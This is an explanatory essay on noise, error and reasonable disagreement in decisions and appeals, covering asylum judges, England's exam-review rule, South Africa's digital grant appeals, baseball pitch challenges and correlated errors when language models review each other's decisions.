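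That was the median gap between underwriters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43 per cent. In a survey of 828 executives, the median answer for how much variation they would expect in expert judgements was 10 per cent. But the audit had no true price to compare with the quotes, so we can't tell from it how many of them were mistakes. According to The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, Kahneman objects to the variation because an insurer or a court is supposed to speak with one voice. On that view, variation is unfair to the customer even if every underwriter can defend her figure.

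Two judges rarely decide the same case, so researchers have to compare judges who are randomly assigned similar cases. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, studied US asylum decisions, including 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami court, a Colombian applicant had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. Gaps this large are hard to explain by differences in the cases. But grant rates alone don't show how often two judges would disagree about the same applicant, or which of them would be wrong.

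*Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) shows how much can still be learned from the rates at which reviewers allow appeals. The two reviewers at the benefits agency allowed 60 and 20 per cent of back-pain appeals. If they received similar cases, they would disagree on at least 40 per cent of them, the minimum occurring if the lenient reviewer would allow every claim that the strict one allows. They could disagree on as many as 80 per cent if they would never allow the same claim. If every claim also has one right answer, their average error rate must be at least 20 per cent.

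In a working-paper version of the article, Fischman applied this method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. Judges' grant rates ranged from 2 to 89 per cent, and he estimated that two randomly chosen judges would disagree on between 26.6 and 51.7 per cent of cases. If each claim had one right answer, the judges got at least 20 per cent wrong. The judges could all have been right only if the law allowed either outcome in at least 84 per cent of cases. The data can't show which account is nearer the truth.

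Whether judges are making mistakes or reasonably disagreeing affects what an appeal can achieve. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and stronger appellate review, which should help if judges are making mistakes. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008) reports that Stephen Legomsky, an immigration-law scholar, cautioned against drastic responses. According to Fischman, Legomsky expected only marginal improvements, partly because he thought that many of the cases had no single right answer. Fischman points out that in such cases it is less obvious why an appeal court should exercise the discretion instead of the first judge.

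### England's rule for exam reviews

Schools in England can ask exam boards to review a student's marks in GCSEs and A levels, the main exams at about 16 and 18. Before 2016, a difference in academic opinion could be enough to change a mark, according to *Marking review and appeals arrangements* (2016), a postcard about the reform. Reviewers may now change a mark only if they find a marking error.

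Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance* defines a marking error as a mark that "could not reasonably have been awarded" for the answer under the mark scheme and the exam board's procedures. The reviewer first looks for administrative mistakes, such as an unmarked page. If the question has only right and wrong answers, she checks whether the student received the right mark. If it calls for academic judgement, she corrects any mistake that did not involve judgement and then considers whether the judgement was unreasonable. If she finds no error, the mark stands. Football has a similar rule that video officials should correct only a "clear and obvious error".

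If a competent examiner could reasonably give an essay anything from 12 to 15 marks, and the first examiner gives 12, the student keeps that mark even if the reviewer would have given 14. If the first examiner had given 6, or had overlooked the last page, the reviewer would correct the mark. The reviewer is not allowed to start from the mark the school wants and ask whether it would be better. If the mark scheme itself is faulty, Ofqual generally expects the board to deal with that outside the review, because changing one student's mark would leave everyone else's marks based on the faulty scheme.

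Ofqual's reason is fairness to students who don't ask for a review. If reviewers could replace a mark of 12 with 14, students whose schools requested reviews would get a second chance at a generous examiner, unlike students with identical essays at other schools.

Research by Ofqual staff supports the distinction on which the rule depends. In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues tested a classification that Black and Newton had proposed in 2016. Under this classification, examiners make an error when they break a procedure or fail to pay attention, for example by giving a mark for "vasoconstricts" when the student wrote that the blood does this rather than the blood vessels. Uncertainty is legitimate when the student's meaning is unclear, or when the mark scheme does not specify how to value an answer with, for instance, good vocabulary but poor paragraphs.

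Experienced examiners marked and reviewed real exam papers, and the researchers picked out answers on which the examiners had disagreed. Every answer fitted at least one category, and many fitted several.

| Source of disagreement | Biology (64 answers) | English language (56 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Broken procedure | 21 | 15 |
| Lapse of attention | 23 | 2 |
| Unclear meaning | 51 | 35 |
| Imprecise mark scheme | 15 | 48 |

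These were unusually difficult answers from papers that schools had already sent for review, so the counts don't describe exam marking in general. But they suggest that reviewers will find more simple lapses in biology than in English, where examiners often disagreed about what earned marks under the mark scheme.

Schools still have a serious objection to the rule. A student who misses a grade by one mark because the examiner was strict has lost it through luck, and the review will confirm the result. The school may also have to pay for the review. Ofqual's *Notice of Intention to impose a Monetary Penalty* records that Pearson, one of the exam boards, charges for a review unless it finds an error that changes the grade. Ofqual's argument about fairness between students doesn't address the complaint that the original mark depended on luck. Clearer mark schemes or a second examiner for every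 essay would reduce the luck for everyone, though double marking would be expensive.

Schools can also object that "unreasonable" is a judgement. Two reviewers may agree that 12 is strict but differ on whether it is too strict. Under the rule, reviewers begin with the existing mark. Morin and colleagues found that reviewers who could see that mark tended to stay close to it, so they may leave some unreasonable marks unchanged. Exam boards must monitor their reviewers, as OCR's *"New era in fairness" for marking reviews* (2016) explains, but monitoring won't remove this tendency if the people checking can see the mark too.

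A benefits agency should be careful about copying the exam rule. Exams rank students against each other, so an extra mark for one can be unfair to the rest, but a disability benefit doesn't rank claimants, and a wrongful refusal may leave someone without an income. The agency could reasonably resolve close cases in favor of the claimant, provided it does so for everyone, including people who never appeal.

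### A blind test for reviewers

An agency can find out how much of its appeal work is reasonable disagreement by giving the same cases to two reviewers. In this invented test, it draws 200 of its 1,000 appeals at random and removes the first decision, the model's score and any notes that reveal them. Two reviewers then decide each case separately, with the evidence an ordinary reviewer would have. Every appealed decision is a refusal, so the agency should mix in some claims it originally granted to keep the reviewers from guessing the first result.

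The agency then compares the reviewers' disagreement with its reversal rate of 40 per cent. Suppose the two reviewers disagree on 19 of the 200 appeals, or 9.5 per cent. If each case has a right answer and the reviewers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, they disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), so *q* is 0.95. If ordinary reviewers are just as accurate and reverse every decision they disagree with, a 40 per cent reversal rate implies that *p* is about 0.61. By the formula, about 92 per cent of the reversals are correct.

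If the reviewers disagree on 75 of the 200 appeals instead, *q* falls to 0.75 and *p* comes out at 0.70. Only 56 per cent of the reversals are then correct. The agency would still be reversing 400 refusals a year, but about 175 of those reversals would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Two reviewers who each allowed 40 per cent of appeals at random would disagree on 48 per cent, so a result near that figure would mean that the outcome depends almost entirely on who opens the file. (What reversal rates reveal about the whole system is a larger question, which a later section takes up.)

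With 200 cases, a disagreement rate of 37.5 per cent could be off by about 7 percentage points either way from sampling alone. Low disagreement may also mean that both reviewers make the same mistakes, so the agency should check some of the cases on which they agree against reliable outside evidence. It should also compare the blind decisions with its ordinary reviewers' decisions in the same cases. If the blind reviewers would have reversed far more refusals, the ordinary reviewers may be deferring to the first decision or applying a standard of review that makes reversal difficult.

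*The Review Lottery* (2026) uses existing records to estimate reviewing noise at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, without sending papers to a second committee. One of its simulations matches the disagreement that NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, measured in 2021. An agency whose files normally have one reviewer would probably still need to run a second-review experiment.

A benefits agency that tests its decisions with blind reviews should decide beforehand what happens to claimants when the reviewers disagree. When two committees reviewed the same papers for the NeurIPS conference in 2021, a paper was accepted if either committee voted to accept it and nobody found a fatal flaw, which added 92 papers to the conference. A similar rule for benefits would cost money but would prevent the test from harming claimants.

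Once both reviewers have decided, they should exchange reasons and use the five questions to classify each disagreement. If one reviewer accepts that she missed a payslip or misread a rule, the agency has found a correctable error. If both still hold their view and a third reviewer finds no mistake, the agency should treat the case as a reasonable disagreement. Suppose reviewers disagree on 3 per cent of wage disputes and 35 per cent of back-pain claims. The agency can then let a single reviewer correct wage decisions with some confidence, but it should write clearer guidance on what "unable to work" means before doing the same for back-pain claims.

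## Giving people a usable way to contest a decision

The claimant whose wage record was outdated can win her appeal only if she learns of the refusal, works out that the record caused it, and gets her termination letter to a reviewer before the deadline. People drop out at each of these steps, and an agency that looks only at the appeals it receives won't notice those who dropped out.

### Notice, reasons and records

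A person contesting a decision first needs a notice that states the decision, when it takes effect, whether software made or prepared it, and how and by when to appeal. The notice also has to reach them. A message inside an app is a poor way to tell a driver that the company has closed his account, because he may no longer be able to log in.

Legal duties to give reasons vary, as described earlier, but a practical test is whether the person can tell from the reason what evidence would answer it. A claimant who is told only "You do not meet the income criteria" cannot. If the notice says "Our records show wages of $1,900 from Harbour Foods in May, and the limit is $1,500", a claimant who left that job in March knows she needs to show when she left.

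She also needs the rest of the data and the rule the agency applied, since the stated reason may not be the only problem. If the agency also counted a back payment as monthly income, she could lose the benefit even after winning the argument about wages. A list of the entries in her file, with the source and date of each, would let her raise both errors at once.

The agency has to save a record when it makes the decision, because it may be unable to reconstruct one later. Suppose the model scores a claim at 41 in April, below the cutoff of 50, and the claim is refused. The agency retrains the model in May, and when a reviewer runs the claim again in June, the score is 53. The reviewer can't tell whether the April refusal was faulty or the model changed. To find out, the reviewer needs the April version of the model, the data as it stood then, the cutoff and rule in force, the score, and a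 note of anything an officer did with it. An agency that rents its model from a supplier should require the supplier to keep old versions. These records contain bank and medical details, so the agency should delete them once every route of appeal has closed.

### Which evidence can overturn a decision

Some organisations may respond to a demand for reasons with the output of an explanation tool. Freiesleben and colleagues asked what a person could prove with three common tools, assuming her intuitions about how the model should behave were correct.

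Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan of 5,000 euros, and the counterfactual explanation is that it would have approved her with another 20 euros of monthly income. She objects that two nearly identical applicants should get the same answer. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval of the hypothetical applicant who earns 20 euros more. Some sharp cutoffs are also justified, such as refusing a loan to a 17-year-old and granting it to someone who has just turned 18.

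Another tool, LIME, runs the model on many slightly altered versions of her application and fits a simple formula to the results, giving each factor a weight. If the weights implied that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, that odd result would suggest that the model's estimates are off for some applicants like her. But correcting the estimates might not move her, or anyone else, across the cutoff.

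The third tool, Anchors, looks for a few conditions that almost always produce the same result among similar applicants. It might find that the model refuses nearly everyone with an existing loan and less than a year in their job. She could reply that her high salary should be enough for approval. But rules of thumb like hers are often wrong, because heavy debts can outweigh a high salary. Even a correct one would only show that the model errs somewhere among similar applicants.

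Most models make some errors, so none of this is enough to reverse the decision to refuse a claimant. This is a persuasive argument against treating an explanation as proof, but explanations can still be useful. If one lists the wages in her file, she may discover that they are out of date.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should, by an organisation's own standards, lead it to reverse a decision. One is incorrect data, so they would let people see their data and run the model on corrected values, which they call "what-if" access. If the right figures raise the loan applicant's score from 41 to 55 and the cutoff is 50, the lender can't defend the refusal without rejecting its own model. A corrected score of 44 would still fall below the cutoff, so the mistake wouldn't have affected the decision.

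People may also contest a decision using relevant evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating may have handwritten notes and a version history showing how she wrote her essay. The accusation may have been reasonable given the data the software had, but become unreasonable once someone reads the notes. The organisation usually has no model that can weigh such evidence, so the student has to persuade a person that it matters.

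The last is *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models with about the same overall accuracy. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models on the same data, and 65 would refuse the applicant while 35 would approve her. Then 35 are wrong about her if she should be refused, and 65 if she should be approved, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 35 per cent chance of being wrong about her, provided her data is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to give people this figure.

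Disagreement between models seems the weakest of the three grounds. Most of the models agree with the refusal, so the disagreement doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. It is more like two competent assessors disagreeing about a back-pain claim, which is a better reason to send the case to a human than to reverse the decision. Training many models also costs money, as Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge.

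They argue that the GDPR may already give Europeans a right to all this evidence. The right to express a point of view could include sending new evidence, and the right to an explanation could include testing how different inputs would change the decision. This reading goes well beyond the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling, which required a company to explain the procedure it had applied but not to let the customer test it.

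### A right to test the system

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a set of "evidentiary rights" that would let people test a system without suing first. People who received an adverse decision would have 30 days to ask for access. They could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application and see how the results changed, but they would not see the model's internal workings. The organisation would have to run the tests on the version of the model that made the decision and keep its logs for three years. If it lost the evidence, it would bear the burden of proof.

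In Stewart's example, a hiring model gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. Her rejection stands, but she now has grounds to appeal, and the employer must then justify the difference in scores.

By the reasoning of Freiesleben and colleagues, the score of 0.71 could be the mistaken one. But Maria objects that her age should not count even if it helps the model predict well, and they deliberately set aside ethical objections of that kind. The two proposals therefore suit different disputes. The benefit claimant needs to enter her correct wages once and see whether the result changes, while Maria has to enter false details.

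Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. Among those that had ended, challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11, or 1 of 13 by another count in the same paper. Challengers lost all four cases in which the organisation gave a detailed explanation but no evidence. Plaintiffs in six cases against online platforms had full access to the evidence and still lost, because American law shielded the platforms from liability.

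Stewart does not claim that access caused the successes, since lawyers tend to take cases they can prove. The coding is also a problem, because one person did all of it and, in borderline cases, counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with strong cases can usually do that, so the measure of access partly measures the strength of the case. We can't tell from these figures how many more people would win if they could test the systems that refused them.

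Few people would know which details to change, either. Stewart proposes that organisations run a standard set of tests on request and report the results in plain language, with publicly funded help for harder cases. An organisation might also make its test system behave better than the live one, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

### South Africa's online-only appeals

Good evidence is of little use unless people have a way to submit it, a deadline they can meet, and help if they need it. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant failed to give applicants an adequate way to submit evidence. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income, and it now pays R370 a month, about US$23. Software checks each applicant's bank account and several government databases. Gaffley, a legal scholar, calls the grant the country's first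 fully digital large-scale social grant programme.

Automated checks on grant applications make mistakes that new evidence could fix. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026), an opinion piece, describes an unemployed person who collects relatives' money for an aunt's funeral. The software treats the deposits as her own means and rejects her application, and nobody gives her a chance to explain them. The bank record is accurate, but it doesn't show that the money was for the funeral.

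The databases can also be wrong. In the grant's first months, the software rejected 2.1 million applicants because they appeared in the unemployment insurance database. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) later said that up to 85 per cent of those rejections, or almost 1.8 million, may have been mistaken, according to a history of the grant in allAfrica's *South Africa*.

An applicant could appeal to a tribunal independent of SASSA, but the rules made a useful appeal almost impossible. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), a judgment on a challenge to the rules, quotes them. Applicants had to appeal online within 90 days of the decision and could not submit any evidence that they had not given SASSA with the original application. The tribunal therefore couldn't consider the documents most likely to show that SASSA was wrong,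 such as an undertaker's invoice from the person with the funeral money or a termination letter from someone with an outdated employment record.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the groups that brought the case put the database error rate at 33 per cent and the share of appeals rejected at 99 per cent. These figures come from only one side. It is hard to believe that the rejection rate is so high just because most people who appealed didn't qualify, when the system's data is so unreliable and there is a ban on correcting it.

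Twala ruled for the groups in January 2025. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that Twala found no reasonable justification for making vulnerable people apply only online, ordered the government to accept applications in person, and ruled that one-off payments and gifts were not income. Twala also wrote that the online-only process had an "ulterior purpose" that reduced uptake of the grant (quoted in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*, 2026). The Treasury had argued that the process was meant to reduce fraud and confirm that applicants qualified. The government conceded that the tribunal's appeal procedure did not allow further evidence, and Twala wrote that the appeal would need to become a complete rehearing.

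The government appealed against the ruling, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. One judge asked why SASSA's offices could not assist people "without the means to even buy a cellphone". Counsel for the Treasury pointed to self-help kiosks, email assistance and call centres. Counsel for SASSA said the system included about 15 million people and that replacing automated processing with human work would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. However, the rules that Twala quoted did not allow people to send the documents needed to correct that information.

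The court reserved judgment. The social development department has since told a parliamentary committee that it can't finalise its plans for permanent income support until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *South Africa*.

The argument about scale is stronger for processing applications than for helping people contest decisions. SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports campaigners' estimate that the online-only system shuts out about 14 per cent of eligible people. SASSA could give those people a counter, a telephone line and a paper form while the software continued to process everyone else's applications.

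The 90-day appeal period ran from the date of the decision, so someone who depends on a borrowed phone may lose weeks of it before seeing the result. An agency can avoid this by starting the period when the person receives the notice and by accepting late appeals for a good reason. SASSA also repeats its bank checks every month, so a new refusal could arrive before the tribunal has dealt with the last one. An appeal should therefore correct the record as well as the decision for the month in dispute.

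The South African rules allowed another person to lodge the appeal on the applicant's behalf. That helper might be a relative, a union official or a librarian who can explain the refusal and work out which document would counter it. But the ban on new evidence meant the helper could not send that document either.

### Who decides to appeal

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in a 1995 article that appeals can correct errors cheaply because people who have been wronged often know something about the mistake and choose to appeal. The reviewing body can then look only at the cases they bring.

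Suppose a reversal is worth $1,200 to a claimant, and an appeal has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding if the refusal was wrong and a 10 per cent chance if it was correct. An appeal is then worth $960 on average to someone wrongly refused and $120 to someone correctly refused. If appealing costs $200 in fees and time, only the wrongly refused person will appeal. The cost separates the two groups only if people have some idea whether they were wronged, the cost falls between the two values, and reviewers can tell good appeals from bad ones, which South Africa's tribunal could hardly do without new evidence.

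A large recent test comes from Major League Baseball, which in 2026 began letting players challenge an umpire's ruling on whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, the area over home plate where a batter is expected to hit the ball. A ball-tracking system decides each challenge. A team can keep challenging until it has failed twice. The batter, catcher or pitcher must decide almost immediately whether to challenge.

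Players challenged 10,557 of umpires' calls in the first season and won 5,686 of those challenges, or 54 per cent, according to an Associated Press summary published by KSL. Umpires get most calls right, so the players were much better than chance at picking out the wrong ones, which supports Shavell's theory.

Catchers won 59 per cent of their challenges, batters 49 per cent and pitchers 40 per cent. This also fits the theory, because a catcher crouches behind the plate and watches the ball into his glove, while the pitcher stands some 18 metres away. Success rates may also differ because catchers challenge pitches that the umpire called outside the zone, batters challenge those he called inside it, and umpires may make one of these mistakes more often than the other.

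The success rate also leaves out every wrong call that nobody challenged. Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz came to bat 686 times without making a challenge, and some of the calls against him were probably wrong.

### When a challenge is worth making

A player with limited challenges has to consider what he would give up by losing one. Let *p* be the chance that the challenge succeeds, *G* the gain from a reversal, and *V* the value of keeping the challenge for later. If he succeeds, he gains *G* and keeps the challenge. If he fails, he loses *V*. On average, the challenge is worth:

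*pG* − (1 − *p*)*V*

This is positive when *p*(*G* + *V*) is greater than *V*, so he should challenge if:

*p* > *V* / (*G* + *V*)

The table applies the rule to invented values.

| Moment | Gain (*G*) | Value of keeping the challenge (*V*) | Challenge if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the game, minor pitch | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Early in the game, crucial pitch | 4 | 2 | 33% |
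| Ninth inning, minor pitch | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Last pitch of the game | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, gave his players much the same rule: "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have."

An unused challenge is worth less as the game goes on, because fewer calls remain to use it on. Players should therefore make more challenges late in the game, on weaker grounds, and win a smaller share of them, which is what happened. The first three innings averaged 1,005 challenges each, and 61 per cent succeeded. The ninth had 1,366, more than any other inning even though many games end halfway through it, and only 40 per cent succeeded.

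So the success rate could fall without players becoming worse judges of a pitch, because doubtful challenges had become worth making. The 40 per cent is an average over doubtful and obvious challenges, not the threshold. A larger *G* may also have contributed, because a call in the ninth inning of a close game can decide the result.

### When people can't judge the odds or afford to lose

The same formula applies to a refundable fee. Pearson charges for an exam review unless it finds an error that changes the grade. If the fee is *F*, a school that cares only about the expected gain should ask for a review when the chance of success exceeds *F* / (*G* + *F*). Fees and limits on the number of challenges both ration reviews by making people risk something, and both depend on people being able to estimate their chances.

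Baseball players get plenty of practice at challenging decisions. Milwaukee's catcher William Contreras made 185 challenges in the season and learned each result almost immediately. A benefit claimant may appeal once in her life, wait months for an answer, and never find out what happened in similar cases.

Suppose an appeal costs a claimant $150 in lost pay and travel, which she won't get back, and a reversal is worth $1,200. She should appeal if her chance of winning is above 12.5 per cent. The claimant with the old wages has an 80 per cent chance, but she assumes that the computer is probably right, puts her chance at 10 per cent and stays at home. Another claimant has a 5 per cent chance, but he is confident and thinks it is 50 per cent, so he appeals. The cost has selected for confidence instead of error. Something like this may be happening in Medicare Advantage, the private plans within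 America's public health insurance for older people, where few patients appeal a refusal although most appeals succeed. (A later section looks at those figures.)

Some people can't afford to appeal even when they would probably win. For a South African applicant, a hypothetical R50 for travel and mobile data is more than an eighth of a month's grant. If she needs that money for food today, an 80 per cent chance of R370 in three months doesn't help her. A richer person could easily risk R50 at the same odds, so a flat fee deters poor people from bringing much stronger cases than it deters richer people from bringing.

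Officials should also consider the stakes when they judge weak appeals. When a refusal leaves someone without an income, *G* is very large, and appealing makes sense even with a small chance of success. A low success rate among such appeals is therefore not a sign of abuse.

A benefits agency should save its reviewers' time rather than charge for appeals or cap their number. A clerk can settle many wage disputes by checking one document, which leaves the assessors free for back-pain claims. The agency can also publish how often each kind of appeal succeeds, so that a claimant whose decision was based on old wages can better estimate their chances.

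### Appeals written with AI

Language models can now turn a refusal letter and a few facts into a competent appeal within minutes, which helps people who struggle with forms or can't afford a lawyer. If this reduces the cost of appealing from $150 to $30, for weak cases as well as strong ones, the claimant in the last example should appeal whenever her chance of success is above 2.5 per cent, instead of 12.5 per cent.

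In the earlier example, a benefits agency wrongly refused 500 of 10,000 claimants. Without AI help, 300 of the 500 appeal, along with 700 people whom the agency rightly refused. If AI help raises those numbers to 450 and 2,550, the agency can triple its review hours or spend a third as long on each file. The table assumes that hurried reviewers are right 80 per cent of the time instead of 90.

| | Without AI help | With AI help, more staff time | With AI help, same staff time |
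|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Minutes per appeal | 45 | 45 | 15 |
| Total staff hours | 750 | 2,250 | 750 |
| Reviewers' accuracy | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 270 | 405 | 360 |
| Right refusals overturned | 70 | 255 | 510 |

If the agency pays for the extra hours, it corrects 135 more wrong refusals, even though its reversal rate falls from 34 to 22 per cent. If it doesn't, more than half of its reversals are mistakes. The actual increase in volume is hard to predict, but an agency that expects an increase should budget for it.

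AI help also makes appeal letters less informative. A reviewer can no longer assume that someone who wrote four careful pages has a serious grievance, and a language model may invent a rule or symptom that damages an honest claim. But it can't supply real evidence that the claimant hasn't given it, such as a termination letter. The agency should therefore ask each person to name the fact or judgement they dispute and attach any supporting evidence, which reviewers should check before reading the argument. Charging a fee to bring the number of appeals back down would deter many of the people the tools had helped.

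People without a phone or an internet connection get none of this help. In a system like South Africa's, AI-written appeals would widen the gap between them and other applicants unless staff at a public counter used the same tools for them.

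## Choosing who or what does the second review

The benefits agency could decide an appeal by running the claim through the same model again, trying a different model, giving the file to a member of staff, convening a panel or sending the case to an outside body. The table compares these options. The costs are rough illustrations that assume one careful staff review takes 45 minutes.

| Reviewer | Cost | Speed | Independence | New evidence | Typical failure |
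|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same system again | Almost nothing | Seconds | None | Only what fits its input fields, such as a corrected wage | Repeats the error |
| Different model | Cents to a few dollars | Minutes | Partial, because models share many errors | Can read documents, but may not be able to check them | Agrees with a wrong answer |
| Staff member | 45 minutes of work | Days or weeks | Separate from the model, but not from the employer | Can ask for documents and question the claimant | Defers to the first decision |
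| Panel of three | 135 minutes, plus scheduling | Weeks | Higher if members vote before they talk | Same as for a staff member | One confident member leads the others |
| Outside body | Highest, since the agency must also prepare the case | Weeks or months | Separate from the employer, but may rely on its file | Depends on its power to demand records | Delay, or a ruling on an incomplete file |

If a decision relied on a wrong input, such as an outdated figure for the claimant's wages, it is reasonable to run the same system again after a clerk corrects the input. If the inputs haven't changed, a language model may still give a different answer because it chooses its words partly at random, but a reversal in the claimant's favor would then be due to chance.

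Independence can mean that the reviewer has no stake in the result, or that her mistakes are unrelated to those in the first decision. A tribunal has no stake in the agency's budget, but it will repeat the agency's mistake if it relies on the same incorrect wage record. A doctor on the agency's payroll may notice something the model missed if she examines a claimant with back pain herself.

An outside body also needs the power to get evidence. In the Netherlands, a city council appoints the municipal ombudsman, and the municipality must cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked eight people from a Dutch municipality, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices to map a tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. The participants identified hazards that were missing from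 the city's public register of algorithms, including people's inability to contest wrongful decisions. An outside reviewer who could consult only the register would have missed these hazards.

### Why shared errors matter

Suppose three reviewers each decide a case with two possible results, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right in 0.8³, or 51.2 per cent, of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4 per cent. A majority vote is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time. If the reviewers share every error, the vote is right only 80 per cent of the time, because all three always reach the same decision.

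Most panels fall somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate how many independent reviewers a panel is worth with this formula:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of reviewers and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much separate information as 1.5 independent reviewers. This figure alone does not predict how often a majority will be right.

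### One language model reviewing another

Recent measurements suggest that buying the reviewing model from a different company adds less independence than an agency might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Models that picked among the three wrong answers at random would have matched 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies built them.

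The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to a contested decision. The models' ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction. Human error may explain part of this, because a mistaken human rating would make every model look wrong in the same way.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. By the formula above, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 71.8 per cent. In a simulation where the models made independent errors, the majority vote was right about 94 per cent of the time.

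Some of the answers counted as errors may have been reasonable disagreements with the annotators. But on the easiest questions, where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent models. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Newer models also seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 98 per cent if their errors had been independent.

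Weaker models made more independent mistakes. The correlation between a leading model's errors and those of a small, openly available model was only 0.07. But the small models were right just 66 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, the formula for a disagreeing reviewer implies that when a small model disagrees with a model that is right 92 per cent of the time, the small model is right in only about 14 per cent of cases. Adding small models to a panel of leading ones improved the majority vote on one set of questions and barely changed it on another.

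Suppose the agency's model and a different model that reviews its decisions are each right in 80 per cent of 1,000 appealed cases. The chance that both are wrong in a given case is 0.2² + *ρ* × 0.2 × 0.8. The table shows how many of the agency model's 200 wrong decisions the reviewing model would catch. Because the two models are equally accurate, the reviewing model would object to as many right decisions as wrong ones.

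| Correlation between errors | Wrong decisions caught | Wrong decisions missed | Right decisions challenged | Share wrong when the models agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 40 | 160 | 6% |
| 0.07 | 149 | 51 | 149 | 7% |
| 0.56 | 70 | 130 | 70 | 15% |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.56, the reviewing model misses 130 of the 200 wrong decisions. Its agreement lowers the chance that a refusal was wrong only from 20 to 15 per cent, too little to justify closing an appeal. Its disagreement is more useful, since half the refusals it flags are wrong. The agency could send those 140 cases to its best human reviewers and still have a person look at the others.

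Virginia Tech uses disagreement in a similar way in admissions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes how a gap between a human reader's and an AI system's assessments of an application essay triggers an additional review.

Adding models would produce more disagreement but would not show which model is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, because models that erred usually chose the same wrong answer. A lawyer might find the right answer among the dissenting ones but could have many to read. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1 per cent of those unanimous answers were wrong.

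None of these tests used real appeals, so the correlation in an agency's own caseload could be higher or lower. The agency can measure it by having both models decide a few hundred cases whose right answers it has established from reliable evidence.

### How well people review a machine's decision

Laws and policies usually assign the second review to a human. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people often can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He also warned that requiring oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. His concern applies to appeals if the reviewer mostly confirms the software's recommendation.

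A human reviewer may show *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. She may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the software did not flag it. She may also *anchor* on the first answer she sees and keep her own estimate too close to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate. The participants anchored on the score, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions grew.

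Experts can make the same mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes another study, in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

How often people follow incorrect advice from an AI system varies a great deal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public in an exercise identifying aeroplanes with an AI system's help. One group followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0 per cent and the other at 3.9 per cent. The exercise could not show how often people would overlook something the system had failed to mention.

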